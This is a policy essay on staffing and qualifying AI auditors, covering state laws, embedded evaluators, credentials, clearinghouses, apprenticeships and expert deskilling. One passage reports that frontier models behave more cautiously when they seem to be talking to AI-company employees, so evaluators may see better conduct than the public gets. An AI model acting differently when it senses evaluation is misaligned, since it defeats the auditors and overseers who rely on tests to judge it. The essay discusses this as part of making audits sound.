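Biologists and security researchers clearly have a role in these audits, but the Illinois Act mentions neither. A firm could meet the Act's wording by hiring people with general AI safety expertise, then audit a company's work on biological weapons risks without any biologists.

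Physicians would have much less to do. If a chatbot gave hundreds of patients the wrong dose of a drug, the Illinois Act wouldn't count that as a catastrophic risk, because bad medical advice isn't among the kinds of behaviour it lists. Invented court cases don't count either. Lawyers would help interpret the requirements and dispute redactions, but nobody would have to check the models' legal advice.

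*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which AVERI published at its launch, covers a broader range of harms that developers need to prevent, including false medical information and faulty code as well as attacks using AI and theft of sensitive data. It argues that publishing more information can't replace auditors, because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, and it calls for auditing capacity to grow rapidly.

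The Massachusetts amendment would have the attorney general explore licensing evaluators to check for personal injury, property damage and other harms too small to count as catastrophic. Physicians would be essential to that work. It would also need far more people than catastrophic-risk evaluations, because someone would have to judge large samples of ordinary answers. Physicians in one grading study spent four minutes on each answer. At that rate, grading 5,000 medical answers once would take one physician 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

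### Auditors who work inside the companies

AI companies have begun letting outside evaluators work in-house without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

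METR has a role at both companies, which fits the impression that few groups can do this work. But in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Critics worry that evaluators who work inside a company every day will lose their independence. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators be embedded, Chiodo said they would get a badge and a desk and have Friday drinks with the staff, until the people they were supposed to criticise became "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

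The risk is plausible, but neither cites a comparison between embedded auditors and others. Auditors who never visit the company can also have conflicts of interest. In Illinois, the company will choose its auditor and pay them every year, so even a remote auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The usual reply is that outside auditors have too little access to the models. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, test GPT-4 before its release, but the testers couldn't fine-tune the model. They also never had access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of their tests.

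An auditor embedded in a company would probably find more problems than an outside auditor, unless friendship with the staff severely impaired their judgment. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an outside auditor can see the evidence for 30% of a company's serious problems and recognises 60% of those, which is 18% of the total. An embedded auditor who can see the evidence for 90% would find more unless friendship with the staff cut the share they recognise from 60% to 20% or less.

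Finding more problems doesn't help the public if the auditor keeps quiet about them. An auditor who protects the company being audited can do more harm than one who doesn't know enough to find the problems, because the public will give more weight to a clean report from someone with full access.

Chiodo thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. But this need for access conflicts with his concern about friendships between auditors and staff, since auditors can't question the staff without getting to know them. It might help to have embedded auditors gather the evidence and conduct the interviews, while colleagues who have never worked at the company decide what the evidence shows. Rotating auditors regularly would also limit friendships,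 but it requires more auditors, who are already scarce.

There is also a dispute over redactions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving this right in a first proposal means "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, because an unredacted report could explain how to get dangerous instructions from a model. But Edwards is right to expect commercial and political pressure over what counts as proprietary. The Massachusetts proposal handles this better than a voluntary agreement, because an independent evaluator would assess the redactions in the company's own risk reports.

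A model may also behave differently when the evaluator works inside a company. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user seems to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. An evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than the public gets.

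Embedded evaluators could run the same tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results, but they may not be able to tell whether this hid their identity from the model. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

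## Credentials, apprenticeship and the supply of future auditors

The Illinois Act and the Massachusetts proposal require auditors to have "demonstrated competence". In most professions people demonstrate competence with a credential, and several organisations offer one in AI auditing or governance. None of the schemes described here requires candidates to find errors in real AI outputs.

### What the existing schemes examine

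ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a certification called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. ISACA originally accepted three such qualifications, added six in July 2025, and now accepts 16. These include accountancy qualifications from Nigeria and Japan, but none in medicine, law or science, so a biologist would first have to qualify as an auditor or accountant.

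ISACA's exam has 90 multiple-choice questions to be answered in 150 minutes. According to ISACA's candidate guide, 46% of it covers AI operations, 33% governance and risk, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. Slides from ISACA (2026) list sensible topics, such as supervising an AI's outputs and taking samples. But every question comes with four possible answers, so candidates never have to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Someone who can pick the best safeguard against invented citations from a list may still miss an invented citation in a legal brief.

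The IAPP, a professional association that began in data privacy, offers a certification called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Anyone can take the exam, which has 100 multiple-choice questions, lasts about three hours, and covers how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should govern it. The certification suits people who run a company's AI policies better than people who audit them.

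ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, applies to organisations rather than individuals. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for developing and using AI. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists competence requirements for auditors and for AI technical experts. Having separate experts is a good idea because auditors can then bring in specialists without having to become specialists themselves. But the certificate covers procedures, so a supplier with a sound procedure for investigating wrong diagnoses could be certified even if its AI often makes them.

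Other organisations certify the individuals who audit these management systems. TRECCERT announced that an American accreditation board had accredited its certification for lead auditors. The accreditation shows that an outside body has examined how the company runs its certification, but it doesn't measure how many errors the certified auditors find.

The British government has not yet created a credential. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) judged certifying professionals more promising than certifying audit methods or accrediting whole firms, but considered the field too young to start at once. The government therefore planned to bring together a group that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government was funding pilots by May 2026.

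| Scheme | Who can enter | What it examines | Must candidates find errors in AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AI audit certification | Qualified auditors and accountants | Governance, operations and audit methods, by multiple choice | No |
| IAPP's AI governance certification | Anyone | AI basics, law and governance, by multiple choice | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies | The body's competence, impartiality and procedures | No |
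| British roadmap | Nobody yet | Skills still to be defined | Undecided |

Cost is probably one reason for the multiple-choice format. Suppose a practical exam gave candidates 60 AI outputs, half with a planted error, and allowed ten minutes for each. It would last ten hours and still measure a candidate's catch rate only to within about 18 percentage points. The organisers would also need new material for every sitting in every field. An employer could collect better evidence more cheaply by planting errors in an auditor's ordinary work over a year, and a certifier could accept that record in place of an exam.

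The existing credentials are useful for company audits, where someone has to plan the work, take samples and document the evidence, but they don't show that the holder can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One creates a public register, and the other lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

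From 1 January 2029, the register law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of the controls that keep an AI system compliant with state law unless they have registered. To register, auditors must supply contact details, any relevant certifications, a description of their services, a standard operating procedure and the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. The law requires no exam, and an auditor with no certifications can apparently register.

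The law requires more of the audit team. Its members must together have the skills the audit needs, "including any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter". An audit of safeguards against biological weapons should therefore involve a biologist, whereas the Illinois Act doesn't clearly require one. But the law doesn't require the state to check the team in advance. The state may investigate if someone complains, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem.

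Licensed accountants have an easier route because the law treats them as meeting its standards of independence and competence if they follow their own profession's rules. California's Government Operations Agency can adopt further standards of competence, so it could require auditors to pass a test with planted errors, but accountants would apparently be exempt.

Legislators also weakened a rule on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. This makes recruiting auditors easier, since they give up less, but an auditor who hopes for a job offer from the company soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

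The second law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't mention physicians or biologists, though the agency may consult anyone relevant.

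Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the law gives them only a weak incentive to do so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified the model before it caused harm. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The final version seems better, because the presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier.

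The legislature also dropped a useful provision for voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the state's audit standards worked. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version of the bill, describes the programmes, but the final text doesn't mention them.

Business groups opposed both laws. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the register premature, because no objective standards exist for judging an auditor's quality. The Business Software Alliance feared a set of rules peculiar to California, while OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Even Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, calls the field young in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

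Bennett is right that being on a list of auditors is little evidence of quality, and some customers will probably mistake registration for approval, despite the disclaimer the state has to publish. But the register will provide the first official count of AI auditors and a place to record complaints about them. Both would help show how serious the shortage is.

California may need the auditors sooner than it planned. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws. In November his administration also recommended mandatory independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. If the legislature agrees, many more companies will need an auditor, perhaps before anyone has set standards for judging auditors.

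### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to companies. Fees from participating companies would pay for the system and help new auditing firms get started.

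The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as was normal there. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. The auditors chosen by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

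The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. It also addressed dishonesty more than ignorance, and even an honest auditor can misjudge a biological risk. Such a judgement is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading.

Random assignment would also let a clearinghouse compare auditors. Suppose it splits 40 evaluations at random between two firms, and one reports serious problems in 12 of its 20 while the other reports them in 3. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the companies had chosen their auditors, the second firm might just have had safer clients. The gap would give the clearinghouse a reason to review both firms' work, though it wouldn't establish which firm was right. With six developers on the Massachusetts schedule, 40 evaluations would take a little over two years.

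The proposal's main weakness is that its fees are opt-in. If participation is also voluntary, the company that most needs a strict auditor can stay out.

### What bank examiners' training offers

American bank regulators train many of their own auditors. A recruit usually takes three to five years, depending on the agency, to become a commissioned examiner, who can lead the examination of a bank. Recruits take courses but learn much of the job in banks, working under commissioned examiners. They might start by judging a few loans, then take on larger parts of an examination, and eventually lead one under an experienced colleague's supervision. They also have to pass a test, called the Uniform Commission Examination at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Technical Evaluation at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

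Much of this would work for AI auditors. An apprentice who audits medical AI could begin by checking doses and citations, then judge whole answers, and later decide which answers to sample and what the results mean. At each stage, the apprentice and a senior auditor would check the same outputs separately, then compare verdicts. Some of the outputs would need known answers, because otherwise the apprentice might learn the senior auditor's mistakes.

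The length of the training is harder to copy. Someone who started a four-year apprenticeship in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, would be finishing it now, and much of what they learned in the first year about how AI systems go wrong would be out of date. If Massachusetts begins evaluations in January 2027, a four-year programme starting that month would produce its first auditors in 2031.

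Training would make more sense if it separated lasting skills from knowledge that soon goes out of date. Sampling, interviewing, weighing evidence and reading sources critically will probably still matter in five years. Because domain experts already have years of training in their field, an apprenticeship of about a year could concentrate on these skills. Short courses could then cover the errors of particular models, with a new test after each major release. Bank examiners also have to keep learning, but banks don't change how they work as often as AI systems do.

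Bank regulators also have an advantage over private audit firms in that they can be more confident of needing examiners in ten years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) notes that regulation has driven some of the demand for AI assurance, while the American government had ordered a review of rules that might hold the AI industry back. A firm that pays for a long apprenticeship could lose customers if the law changes, or an AI company could hire its apprentices away.

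The earlier estimate for Massachusetts was 81 full-time auditors. The number of apprentices needed to maintain that workforce depends on how long the training takes and how many auditors leave each year. If a quarter of apprentices drop out before they finish, the numbers are roughly:

| Length of training | Apprentices needed if 10% of auditors leave each year | If 25% leave |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 | 24 |
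| Four years | 38 | 95 |

In the worst case, apprentices would outnumber auditors, who would have little time for anything but teaching. Shorter training helps a lot, but so does retaining auditors. A regulator that wants more of them should probably pay as much attention to salaries and working conditions as to courses.

### Whether experts lose skill when they use AI

Apprenticeships depend on enough people continuing to learn the underlying profession. AI could undermine this if experts get worse at the work they hand over to it, or if juniors never learn to do that work.

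A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, suggests that the first of these can happen quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether they used it, so they still did many without it.

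The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When they worked without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

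The study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The patients may also have differed, although the drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often in the second period than they had without it in the first. That difference could be chance, or something other than loss of skill may have lowered all the later results.

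Three months also seems a short time to forget what they learned in 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors may have kept their skill but become less attentive because they were used to a machine pointing things out. Either is bad for the patient, but reminders or a few days of practice might fix inattention, while lost skill would need proper retraining.

A stronger study would randomly assign clinics to work with or without AI for a year. All the doctors would then work without AI for a month, and the researchers would compare their detection rates week by week. If the doctors who had used AI caught up within days, inattention would be the more likely explanation.

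The Polish study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes. These are different skills, but they overlap when the AI misses something, because the doctor then has to find it without the AI's help.

### How juniors will learn

All the Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy before they used the AI, so the study can't show what happens to people who train with it from the start. Those trainees may be worse off, because they have no earlier skill to recover. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones did. If they learned to do this by reading scans unaided for years, radiologists who always have AI may never learn it.

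AI could also help juniors learn faster, for instance by giving them immediate feedback on far more cases than a senior colleague would have time to discuss. Whether it does depends on how they use it, because juniors who only approve the AI's answers get little of the practice they would get from writing down their own answers first.

*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that a new California law bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Junior lawyers have usually learned to read cases by doing such work, so the law may preserve some of their training. But it also applies to partners with 30 years' experience, who no longer need the practice. A ban may also lead some lawyers to hide their use of AI, as the New Jersey law intern did.

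Employers could give up less and still protect practice by setting aside a share of the work for people to do without AI. This would also let them see whether unaided skill was falling, as the Polish clinics could. The work done without AI may be worse, however. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in about 3 more patients per 100 with AI than without it in the same period, although this could be chance. If the difference is real, working without AI on one day in ten would mean missing adenomas in about 3 more patients per 1,000. At least for scans and other work that doesn't have to happen live, a hospital could avoid most of that harm by having the doctor examine the recording alone before running the AI on it.

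### Full-time and part-time auditors

An organisation can employ domain experts as full-time auditors, or hire practitioners who audit for a few hours a week and otherwise work in a clinic, court or laboratory.

Full-time auditors get more practice than part-time ones. An auditor who checks 20 outputs a day, 5% of them wrong, sees about 220 errors in a 44-week year when working full time and about 44 when working one day a week. Full-timers also find it easier to keep up with new models. If keeping up takes 20 hours a year, it uses about 1% of a full-timer's working hours and 6% of the hours of someone who audits one day a week. A member of OpenAI's early red teaming network who worked only five hours a year would not have had enough time for it.

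A physician who stops seeing patients to audit full time will gradually fall behind on new treatments, and may lose the sense of how patients would act on an AI system's answer. The extra practice at auditing also teaches little unless auditors get feedback on the errors they missed.

Neither part-time nor full-time auditors are clearly more independent. A part-time auditor doesn't depend on auditing for a living, so they can risk offending a client, but their main employer may use the AI in question or have a contract with its developer. A full-time auditor doesn't have that conflict, but they could lose their job over a harsh report if one developer provides most of their firm's income.

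How much time auditors should spend away from their profession probably depends on what they audit. Checking medical or legal answers takes current professional knowledge, so practitioners who audit about one day a week seem the better choice, with a few full-time staff to choose the samples, plant errors and keep the records. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes weeks of continuous work with secret material. A biologist could do this full-time for a year or two, then return to the laboratory before their practical knowledge became too dated.

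These are judgements rather than findings. An audit firm could test them by giving the same outputs to full-time auditors, practitioners who audit one day a week, and those who audit occasionally, then comparing their catch rates and false-alarm rates. Ideally, the firm would assign people to these schedules at random, since those who choose to leave practice may differ from those who stay, and test them again after a year.
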